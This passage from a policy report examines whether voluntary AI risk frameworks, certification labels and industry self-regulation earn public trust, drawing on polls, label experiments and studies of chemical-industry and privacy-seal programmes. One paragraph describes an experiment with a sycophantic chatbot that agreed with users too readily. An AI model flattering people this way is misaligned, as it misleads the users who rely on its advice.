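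American polls show a similar pattern. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 US adults on 18–19 June, found that 89% supported requiring AI companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. The same share supported requiring an independent review before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found 86% in favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Most respondents supported standards, but these questions were about standards that companies would have to meet.

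People are much less keen on leaving the work to companies. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September in which 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. When Verasight also asked about the regulations AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43% thought the main aim was to benefit the companies and 9% thought it was to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and a third said they did not know enough to judge.

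Support for self-regulation is much lower when people have to choose between industry and other regulators. In the Melbourne survey, where people could approve of every regulator, 65% approved of industry. Americans polled for Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and 21% picked AI companies. Verasight asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 16% said the companies, while 49% said the government. The Melbourne figure covers 47 countries and the other two cover only the United States, so question format can't account for the whole difference. But people who accept companies taking part in regulation may still not want them to have the final say.

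### Doubts about government

Many people don't trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, which complicates the case for binding rules. In an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, which Stanford HAI includes in its report, 54% said they had this trust. The share was highest in Singapore, at 81%, and lowest in the United States, at 31%.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted on 17–23 February 2026. In the survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Fewer (59%) had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. People who think standards suffice could fairly cite the greater doubt about government.

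The order changes with the question. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), from the University of Southern California, describes a survey of 2,980 Americans in October. Asked whom they trusted to do what is best for society in developing data centres, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all, and 59% said the same of the national government. These answers may partly reflect local worries about data centres, so Pew's question is more relevant to AI safety. Yet 76% in the Southern California survey also said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, so most evidently want more from a government they don't much trust.

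Some people may doubt the government because it has done so little, and others may expect it to favour the industry. In Parker's British poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. People with this worry would gain little confidence from a law they thought companies had written, but they might accept one that an independent body enforced. That would explain why independent experts came first in the Navigator poll, at 48%, ahead of a new federal agency at 33%. Another 17% trusted none of the bodies listed. However, a dedicated independent regulator was the least popular choice in the Melbourne survey, so support for independence may not carry over to every new agency.

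Confidence in regulators also depends on who is in power. Between Pew's surveys of 2024 and 2026, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. A federal framework could gain or lose credibility in the same way after an election, particularly when a new administration can order changes to its text. A change of party would not reassure many people, however. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

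These doubts count against voluntary frameworks too. A patient who hears that a vendor follows the AI RMF has to trust that a government agency wrote a good framework and that the vendor applied it honestly.

### How wording changes the answer

An Australian survey shows how much the choice of options matters. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) gives the results of an online survey of 2,010 adults on 20–28 January 2026. The pollsters offered three approaches:

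- "Strict rules that limit risk, even if it slows innovation" (36% chose this)
- "A balanced approach — clear rules to protect people, but still allow innovation" (53%)
- "Minimal rules — let the market decide and only regulate if issues arise" (5%)

The middle option is hard to turn down because it promises protection and innovation without any trade-off. The pollsters then asked everyone who had chosen it which way they leaned, even slightly. With those answers included, 69% favoured strict rules and 22% minimal rules. About three in five of those who had chosen balance leaned towards strict rules. A government could cite the first result to support light regulation, and a campaigner could cite the second to support tough law. The sponsor is itself a campaign group, but it published both results. Neither question mentions voluntary standards, and someone who chose "clear rules" might have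 had either a law or an industry code in mind.

Other surveys use wording that makes regulation look less attractive. Ipsos and Google asked people in 21 countries to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation and protecting industries through regulation. Stanford HAI reports that 58% chose innovation and 41% regulation. The Melbourne team, by contrast, asked only whether AI needs regulation.

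Poll results also depend on whether people can say they are unsure. Verasight's questions on mandatory testing and disclosure offered only degrees of support and opposition, and support reached 89%. The Civic Health and Institutions Project, which polls in all 50 US states, asked in 2025 whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. About a third said they were not sure, 41% said not far enough and 27% said too far. More people were still concerned about weak rules than strong ones, but the margin was much smaller than in polls without an unsure option.

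People may also be less sure of their views than the percentages suggest, because they know little about existing policy. None of these pollsters asked about the AI RMF, but most of the public has probably never heard of it. Only 9% of Australians in the January survey had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or National AI Plan. In the Czech Republic, only 5% of people in the Melbourne survey knew of any AI law, regulation or policy, although the EU AI Act had entered into force in August 2024. A framework or law can't directly reassure people who don't know it exists, though it might still improve the AI systems they use.

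Even informed respondents can only predict what would make them trust AI. Someone who tells a pollster that independent testing would raise their trust might not look for a certificate when choosing an AI product, or pay more for a product that has one. Experiments that show a label or rule to some people and not to others test its effect better than surveys do.

### Whether people who use AI trust it

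Some people use AI without being willing to trust it, so growth in its use does not show that voluntary measures have been reassuring enough. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of respondents used AI at least every few months but only 46% were willing to trust it, which means at least 20% used it without being willing to trust it.

The gap is wider in the March Quinnipiac poll, where 51% of US adults had used AI to research a topic but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. So at least 30% of adults, or almost six in ten of those who had used AI for research, didn't trust it that much.

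Trust has not grown along with use. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 37% of respondents used AI for research and 22% trusted its information at least most of the time. Over the next year, research use rose by 14 points, but trust did not change. Gillespie and colleagues compared 17 countries in late 2022 and 2024 and found that the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while willingness to rely on AI fell in most of the countries. They suggest that experience showed people the technology's faults, in which case part of the decline was a healthy correction.

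Frequent users also want rules. In the University of Southern California's October survey, 73% of daily users said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, close to the 76% among people who never use it. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation. The poll ran on 1–5 October, days after leading AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety standards at the White House. Australian users were more relaxed than non-users about the pace of AI, but 52% still thought it was moving too fast, and 54% thought AI companies were probably pursuing profit at any cost.

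In the Melbourne survey, people who trusted AI more still tended to use it more. The correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.23, so differences in trust are associated with about 23% of the variation in use. Many people presumably use AI because it saves time, because their employer expects it, or because they can check the answer.

But about two-thirds of employees in the Melbourne survey reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Some of them may tell pollsters they don't trust AI but rely on it anyway. The mistakes suggest that some of this reliance is unwarranted.

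## Experiments: how labels, certificates and rules change trust

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which is in the same US department as NIST, argues that certification can help build a trustworthy market for AI. In most of the experiments below, a label makes people more willing to trust an AI system, at least for a few minutes. There is much less evidence that people trust a rigorous label more than a weak one.

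### Certification labels for AI

In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss certificate that requires an outside audit against 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again with the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by about 8 points for high-stakes uses and 5 for low-stakes ones.

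The study had no control group. Participants answered the same question before and after reading a description of the label, so they could easily guess which way the researchers expected their answers to move. The foundation behind the label also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, although independent researchers designed the study and analysed the results.

Random assignment deals with the first problem, and *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) used it in three studies. All participants in the first two studies and half of those in the third imagined applying for a job through MyJob, an invented AI system that decides whom to invite for an interview. The other half considered a music recommender. Participants rated the system's competence and their intention to use it on seven-point scales. A simple label stated only that the system was certified,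 while a detailed one also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group.

| Participants | Comparison | Rise in trust in the system's competence | Rise in intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, mostly young adults recruited online | Simple label or no label | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 232, recruited the same way | Simple label or no label | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| The same 232 | Detailed label or no label | 2.63 | 2.46 |
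| 846, similar to the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity | Detailed label or a statement that the system has no certificate | 0.79 | 0.64 |

All of these effects are statistically significant, but their size is uncertain. The simple label's effect for MyJob was twice as large in the second study as in the first, even though both studies recruited participants in the same way. The third study has the best sample but an unusual comparison. Its control group read that the system "has not received a certification label", a statement that few real products would carry. Part of the gap may therefore come from suspicion of the uncertified system.

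The label worked about as well for music as for job applications, whereas in the Swiss study it had a larger effect when the stakes were high. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people use a label as a shortcut and assume the certifier has already considered the risks. If so, patients might examine a label on an X-ray tool no more carefully than they would a label on a playlist.

Participants in the third study each rated two systems, at least one of which had no certificate. Those who saw one certified and one uncertified system trusted the uncertified one's competence 0.3 points less than those who saw two uncertified systems. The cause is unclear, because half of the participants rated the uncertified system before they saw any label. If the effect is real, a careful company without a certificate loses trust when a competitor gets one, even if the certificate requires little.

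*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally did not change trust, though trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. One possible explanation is that labels only help systems that people doubt. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing. The Swiss results fit this loosely, since willingness to use AI in hiring rose from 36 to 64 points, while for price comparison it rose only from 75 to 80. But according to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), the same theory predicts that labels help moderately trustworthy systems most and those at either extreme less. Because the two papers describe the theory so differently, it is not yet much help in predicting which labels will work.

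### Who stands behind the label

None of these experiments shows whether people care who did the checking. In the third study by de Almeida and colleagues, everyone who saw the label was told that a specialist foundation had awarded it, so the researchers could not compare certifiers.

Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, varied the certifier. Depending on their group, 404 UK adults read that the government, a non-governmental organisation (NGO), a commercial auditor or the company itself would test AI systems against principles from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Participants then rated their approval of this arrangement from 1 to 7 for eight uses of AI, including analysing medical scans.

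| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| NGO | 4.47 |
| Commercial auditor | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

Government scored significantly higher than the auditor and the company, but the other differences could be due to chance. Government's advantage appeared for health and public safety but not for finance or the allocation of housing and pensions. The experiment is only indirect evidence about trust, because people can approve of a certifier without trusting the AI it certifies.

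The bottom two rows are the most awkward for supporters of independent audits, because participants rated a company with an outside auditor barely higher than one that declared its own compliance. With about 100 people in each group, the study could have missed a true difference of up to about half a point. Blösser and Weihrauch think participants may not have understood the distinction, and may have assumed that a company declaring its own compliance has an ethics board or similar internal checks. Participants might instead have understood the distinction but doubted that a commercial auditor would be independent. In both cases, a company that paid for an audit would get little extra approval.

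People express clearer preferences when they can compare options. In a pilot study, Blösser and Weihrauch showed 302 people all the options, and the preference for government and NGOs over commercial auditors and self-declaration was stronger. Scharowski and colleagues asked participants who should award a label, and 49% named the government, 37% an NGO and 5% a company. But a shopper or patient usually sees only one label at a time.

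People may also misunderstand what a label covers. The Swiss team interviewed 12 people about the Digital Trust Label, and only two said that its criterion of "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. Some pointed out that the label did not cover accuracy and worried that it could lead to blind trust. In the study by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants most wanted seals to show that somebody had verified the AI system, but they understood verification seals least.

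Extra wording can raise trust without extra checking. The detailed label in the second MyJob study raised trust in the system's competence by about half a point more than the simple one, although it gave no evidence of a stricter audit. But *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) found that the "trustworthy" label had no significant effect on whether people thought AI in cars abuses the information it has about its users.

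### Why a successful label can help both sides of the argument

In the signalling model, a claim is informative if careless companies find it too costly to make. The experiments indicate that customers also have to reward the costly claim more than the cheap one. Suppose any label brings a company 100 in extra sales, a rigorous audit costs 60 and a self-declaration costs 10. Even a careful company makes 90 from the self-declaration and only 40 from the audit, so it has no commercial reason to be audited. If customers were more sceptical and a self-declaration brought in only 40, the company would make 30 from it and do better with the audit.

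The case for voluntary schemes depends on labels raising trust, because few companies will pay for an audit that customers ignore. But if a label raises trust regardless of its rigour, it also rewards companies that have done nothing to earn that trust. Patients would then trust a tool that misses 8 cancers in 100 as much as one that misses 5, as long as both had a seal. To show that a voluntary scheme produces warranted trust, an experiment would have to find that trust rises more for the better system. The MyJob studies can't test this because the system they describe is invented and has no error rate, so trust in it can be neither right nor wrong.

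### Grades, security labels and prices

People can tell a good label from a bad one if the label states a grade. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 people saw fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels that graded the products' trustworthiness from low to high. Higher grades increased trust, intention to use the product and how much people thought it was worth. An earlier study of data-security labels with 102 people (Pfeuffer, 2025) found the same pattern for trust and price. It also found that text labels produced more trust than graphic ones with the same information.

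In both studies, people rated products without a label about the same as products with a middle grade. Under a voluntary scheme, a company whose product earns the lowest grade would therefore do better to leave the label off. The same goes for an ordinary certificate, because customers can't tell a product that failed the audit from one that never applied. A law that made every company display its grade would remove this option. Both studies were small, though, and the products did not exist, so nobody could spend money on them.

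Research on security labels for connected devices, such as home cameras, looks more closely at willingness to buy. *Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (2023) describes a survey of 1,371 people on how well different privacy facts conveyed risk and affected their willingness to buy a device. It also describes a study in which 180 people saw labels with up to five security and privacy factors and were willing to pay a substantial premium for better practices. *Security Update Labels* (2019) cites research in which people cared about security and privacy when buying a home camera or smart thermostat, but not a smart toothbrush.

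These results show that people value security when they learn about it from a label, but not whether buyers would trust the same statement less if it came from the manufacturer without an outside test. *Security Update Labels* proposes a mandatory label about security updates that needs no outside testing before sale. This could work for updates, because buyers can later see whether the manufacturer delivers them. A patient can't similarly check whether an X-ray tool is as accurate as labeled.

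### What happens once people use the system

In most of these experiments, participants never use the AI. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an AI company's second-hand summary, describes an exception in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before use, people with a certified system trusted it about 11% more than people with an uncertified one, and were about 5% less vigilant. After use, the system's reliability mattered far more than the certificate. Certified systems that performed badly also fell further short of expectations than uncertified ones, and this larger shortfall reduced trust.

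This is encouraging because it suggests that experience can correct unwarranted trust. A certifier would also have reason to worry about approving bad systems. But people have to notice the errors first, and a patient may not learn for months that a tool has missed a cancer. Even when the system was unreliable, the certificate had the benefit of making users follow correct advice more often, though they still need to stay vigilant to reject wrong advice.

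A label can also change what people say about an AI system more than it changes how they respond to it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports on 2,610 people who discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that agreed with them too readily. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one of three warnings or none. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, less than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The warnings had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. Certificates might work differently, but this result is a reason not to treat a higher trust rating as proof that people will rely on a system more.

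These studies also do not show how long the effects last. The Swiss survey took about 15 minutes, and its participants gave their second ratings soon after reading what the label meant. Outside an experiment, a patient might not notice a seal in a hospital corridor. De Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that their label was new to participants and that familiarity could change its effect. The effect might fade as the novelty wears off, or grow if many companies use the label and people come to recognise it.

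The participants were also individuals imagining themselves as applicants, patients or shoppers, whereas organisations buy much of the AI that affects people's lives. A hospital's purchasing staff can ask for the full audit report or test the tool themselves, so they may be better than patients at telling a strong certificate from a weak one. But they might also insist on a certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, to protect themselves from blame if something goes wrong. The certificate would then help sell the tool even if nobody at the hospital trusted the tool more.

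## Observational studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

For decades, researchers in other industries have used records of pollution, accidents and junk email to study whether companies that carry a label behave better than companies that don't. Experiments don't show this, because they measure how people react to a label on an imaginary product.

The results of these studies are hard to interpret because companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme. If members pollute less than non-members, the programme may have made them cleaner, or clean companies may have joined because joining was easy for them. If members pollute more, the programme may have made them complacent, or dirty companies may have joined for protection. A test of NIST's first claim, that managing risk makes systems more trustworthy, has to separate these explanations because the claim is causal. Someone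 deciding whether to trust a member only needs to know whether members are better on average, whether or not the programme is the reason.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and government think lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe.

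Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Like the AI RMF, it set out what companies should do and left them to decide what to achieve. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no figure, and a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves every year, without an outside audit. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

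King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the programme with data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which US factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

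As adverse selection predicts, firms that were dirtier than expected were more likely to be members, and so were firms in dirtier branches. But large firms and firms with familiar names also joined more often, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

From 1990 to 1996, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than comparable non-members. The yearly gap was small, at 0.045, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.4 in yearly changes. To account for self-selection, King and Lenox then compared each firm before and after it joined or left, which removes any lasting difference between firms that join and those that don't. The estimated improvement was still slower for members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms changed status. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that members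 improved faster, but only weaker evidence that they improved more slowly.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger wanted a better answer to the selection problem. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their work, they also criticised the data that King and Lenox had used to estimate changes in plant size. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

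To solve this, they looked for factors that economists call instrumental variables, which here affect whether a firm joins but not how much a particular plant pollutes. Suppose a firm has to clean up its New Jersey plant because of local pressure. Joining Responsible Care costs the firm less, since it must do part of the work anyway. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Any later change in the Louisiana plant's pollution is more likely to be due to the programme.

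*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants owned by programme members had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all plants was falling by 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline.

The exact size of this effect is uncertain. The early version, which covered fewer plants, found no reduction on average, and only some of its calculations showed a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee. The method can also give the wrong result if a firm's plants affect each other. Responsible Care would look better than it was if a firm copied New Jersey's cleaner equipment in Louisiana, and worse if it moved its dirtiest production there. But neither version found any evidence that the programme reduced pollution.

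The programme may have reduced accidents, however. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used similar data and found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, or 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same.

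The contrast may arise because an accident can destroy a company's own plant and injure its staff, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If so, companies would use shared advice on preventing accidents even if nobody checked. This fits the theoretical model of a race between AI companies, in which a voluntary standard is stable only if carelessness does enough harm to the careless company.

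### What outside certification changed

The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported King and Lenox's findings. The industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, also required members to have their management systems independently certified. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years.

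The programme ran first without outside audits and then with them, so researchers could test whether the audits made a difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. Comparing changes removes the effect of any constant difference between members and non-members. The paper found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

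This result counts against the view that voluntary standards work if they are audited. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), contains two possible explanations. The first is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether its emissions were low. In the terms of the signalling model, certification made it riskier to lie about having a system but no riskier to pollute. The second is that government rules covered 13% of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002, which may have left less for a voluntary programme to improve.

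### ISO 14001

In 1996 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched ISO 14001, an environmental management standard modelled on its earlier quality-management standards, which include ISO 9001. A plant that wants a certificate must review its environmental practices, adopt a plan, assign responsibilities and have a way to correct problems. It doesn't have to reach any particular level of emissions. In the early years, each plant spent from $25,000 to more than $100,000 to set up the system and have an outside body audit it.

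The best evidence that such a certificate can work comes from Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005). They studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean-air law, 151 of them certified by December 2001, and measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of that law. To account for self-selection, they first estimated how likely each facility was to join the programme, based on its past violations, inspections, size, emissions and neighbourhood. They then estimated the effect of certification, correcting for unmeasured factors that might influence both joining and compliance.

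Potoski and Prakash estimate that facilities certified to ISO 14001 spent about 25 fewer days a year out of compliance than they would have without the certificate. On average, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the rest 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the correction for self-selection being right. That correction relies partly on the assumption that a facility's past emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join ISO 14001, although Potoski and Prakash report that their results do not depend on this assumption. Some facilities may also have received their certificates partway through the two years studied.

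A plant could break fewer clean-air rules without polluting less, because many of the rules concern equipment, permits and record-keeping. A management system is well suited to reminding people of such duties. However, *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified plants cut their emissions more than others.

King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, argue that suppliers use ISO 14001 certification to reassure buyers who can't easily inspect them, such as buyers in other countries. According to a review of this research by Vidovic and colleagues, the study found that certification was a sign of a supplier's continuing efforts to improve its management system but was not associated with lower emissions. The review also cites two studies that found benefits, one of them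 specifically for early adopters. On balance, the evidence for ISO 14001 is favourable but mixed.

A recent result is more favourable, but the evidence is much weaker. *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), published by Estonia's standards body, EVS, reports preliminary research by its Canadian counterpart. In that research, a 1% rise in certificates was associated with a 0.14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. This is a correlation between national totals, and countries that adopt more certificates may also be closing coal plants or moving from manufacturing to services. Both organisations also have an interest in promoting standards.

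### Website privacy seals

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, set out to measure self-selection, which researchers studying the chemical industry try to remove from their results. Companies such as TRUSTe sold seals that websites could display to show that they handled personal data properly. Edelman used automated tests by a security company, SiteAdvisor, to check whether trustworthy sites were more likely to have a seal. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

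Edelman compared about half a million popular sites:

| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Untrustworthy share of sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

A visitor who saw a TRUSTe seal thus had reason to trust the site slightly less. The pattern remained when Edelman took account of a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail the tests in more ways. It also seems to have grown over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that less trustworthy sites could then benefit from that reputation by paying for the seal.

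TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year for certification and relied mainly on their self-assessments. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Between January 2003 and Edelman's study, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more closely, and Edelman presents it as a more promising model, but the evidence for this is thin. Of the 287 sites with its seal, 3 were untrustworthy. At the rate for sites without the seal, about 7 would have been, and that difference could be chance. In Edelman's regressions, the seal had no statistically significant link with trustworthiness, and among the more complex sites the estimated link was negative. The programme was also slow and small, and it later closed to new applicants.

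Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor did not test for the same things as TRUSTe. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules if it followed its own privacy policy. TRUSTe (2006) raised this difference in testing in response to an earlier version of the study, adding that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful one had to change something first. It also said that, of four sites Edelman had named, two had left the programme and one had never been in it. The objection about testing has some force as a defence of TRUSTe's honesty, but less as a defence of the seal's value, since few visitors would have known that a privacy seal did not cover spyware.

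Later events supported Edelman's doubts about TRUSTe's checks. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and the FTC (2015) approved a final order barring it from misrepresenting how it certifies companies. People who trusted the seal needed someone to check TRUSTe itself, and a public agency with legal powers did so only several years after the alleged lapses began.

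### Do audits, expulsion and disclosure explain the results?

| Programme | Outside audit | Power to expel | Public disclosure | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | Not required | Yes, but never used in its first decade | Self-assessments went to the association; federal law made emissions public | No faster improvement (King and Lenox); 15.9% more pollution (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger); fewer accidents (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) |
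| Responsible Care from 2005 | Required, covering management systems | Yes | Environmental data on the association's website | No discernible change in emissions (Vidovic and colleagues) or accidents (Li and colleagues) |
| ISO 14001 | Yes, repeated annually | No clear sanction beyond the need to recertify | Names of certified plants, but not audit findings | About 25 fewer days a year out of compliance (Potoski and Prakash); mixed results on emissions |
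| TRUSTe | By TRUSTe, mainly from sites' own assessments | Yes, used twice in ten years | Names of members, and summaries of complaints | Members more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy (Edelman) |
| BBBOnLine | By the Better Business Bureau, in more detail | Not reported by Edelman | Names of members | Members slightly better, but possibly by chance (Edelman) |

ISO 14001 and BBBOnLine had more rigorous checks than TRUSTe or the early Responsible Care, and they did better. However, Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001 and got no measurable benefit from it. It also seems to have prevented accidents before it had any outside audits. If both findings about Responsible Care are right, an audit was neither enough to improve a programme nor always necessary.

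Plants in the two certified programmes were also audited for different reasons. Those with ISO 14001 certificates had generally sought them, while Responsible Care members had to accept an audit or leave their trade association. An audit may help managers who already want to improve but do little for those who want only the certificate.

These programmes hardly ever expelled members, so we can't tell from them what would happen if a programme regularly expelled bad ones. Disclosure doesn't distinguish the chemical programmes either, because the Toxics Release Inventory covered both members and non-members.

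The table has five rows and compares three features, but the programmes also differed in at least three other ways, including their industries, the years they covered and the outcomes researchers judged them by. Almost any explanation can therefore be made to fit. The comparison of Responsible Care before and after 2005 is more informative than the rest of the table because much else about the programme stayed the same, though the change in its codes and the growth of regulation complicate this comparison too.

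The threat of government action may matter more than any feature in the table. King and Lenox point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that, according to the political scientist Joseph Rees, greatly reduced the risk of accidents at US nuclear plants. The institute twice gave the federal nuclear regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Where ISO 14001 worked, the plants already faced air-pollution inspections, and plants with more inspections were more likely to join. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that it would have worked as well under weaker laws. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King likewise concludes that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that they need clear and impartial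 evaluation.

### From chemical plants to AI

Like the early Responsible Care programme, the AI RMF requires no particular result and has no outside check. ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to ISO 14001 because it uses outside auditors. If these comparisons hold, the AI RMF alone is unlikely to make careless companies careful. ISO/IEC 42001 certification might help willing companies keep track of their duties, but a patient could not infer from it that an X-ray tool misses few cancers.

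These predictions are much harder to test for AI. King and Lenox could compare firms because, even before Responsible Care existed, a law required every large plant to report the weight of each chemical it released. They wrote that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries. A similar study of AI would need data on harm caused by members and non-members, collected in the same way and starting before the framework appeared.

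Some AI harms would suit this approach. Hospitals could count the cancers that X-ray tools miss, provided they agreed on which later diagnoses to include. It is less clear how to count bad advice from a chatbot, or unfairness in a hiring tool, which depends on the definition of fairness used. A small increase in the chance of a catastrophe may produce nothing to count before the catastrophe happens.

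Even measuring chemical pollution required some judgement. King and Lenox had to decide how much worse a pound of arsenic is than a pound of alcohol, and the scale they used had a correlation of only 0.43 with a newer government scale. They reran their analysis with another set of weights, and their findings did not change. Researchers can't rerun an analysis of AI harms this way until someone records the harms.

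The small number of frontier AI developers is another obstacle. The accident study implies a rate of about 4.3 accidents per 100 chemical plants a year without Responsible Care. At the same rate, ten frontier developers would have one accident between them every 2.3 years. If a voluntary framework cut the rate by 69.3%, they would have one every 7.6 years, but it could take decides to distinguish that reduction from chance. The leading companies also tend to join the same commitments, which leaves few comparable non-members.

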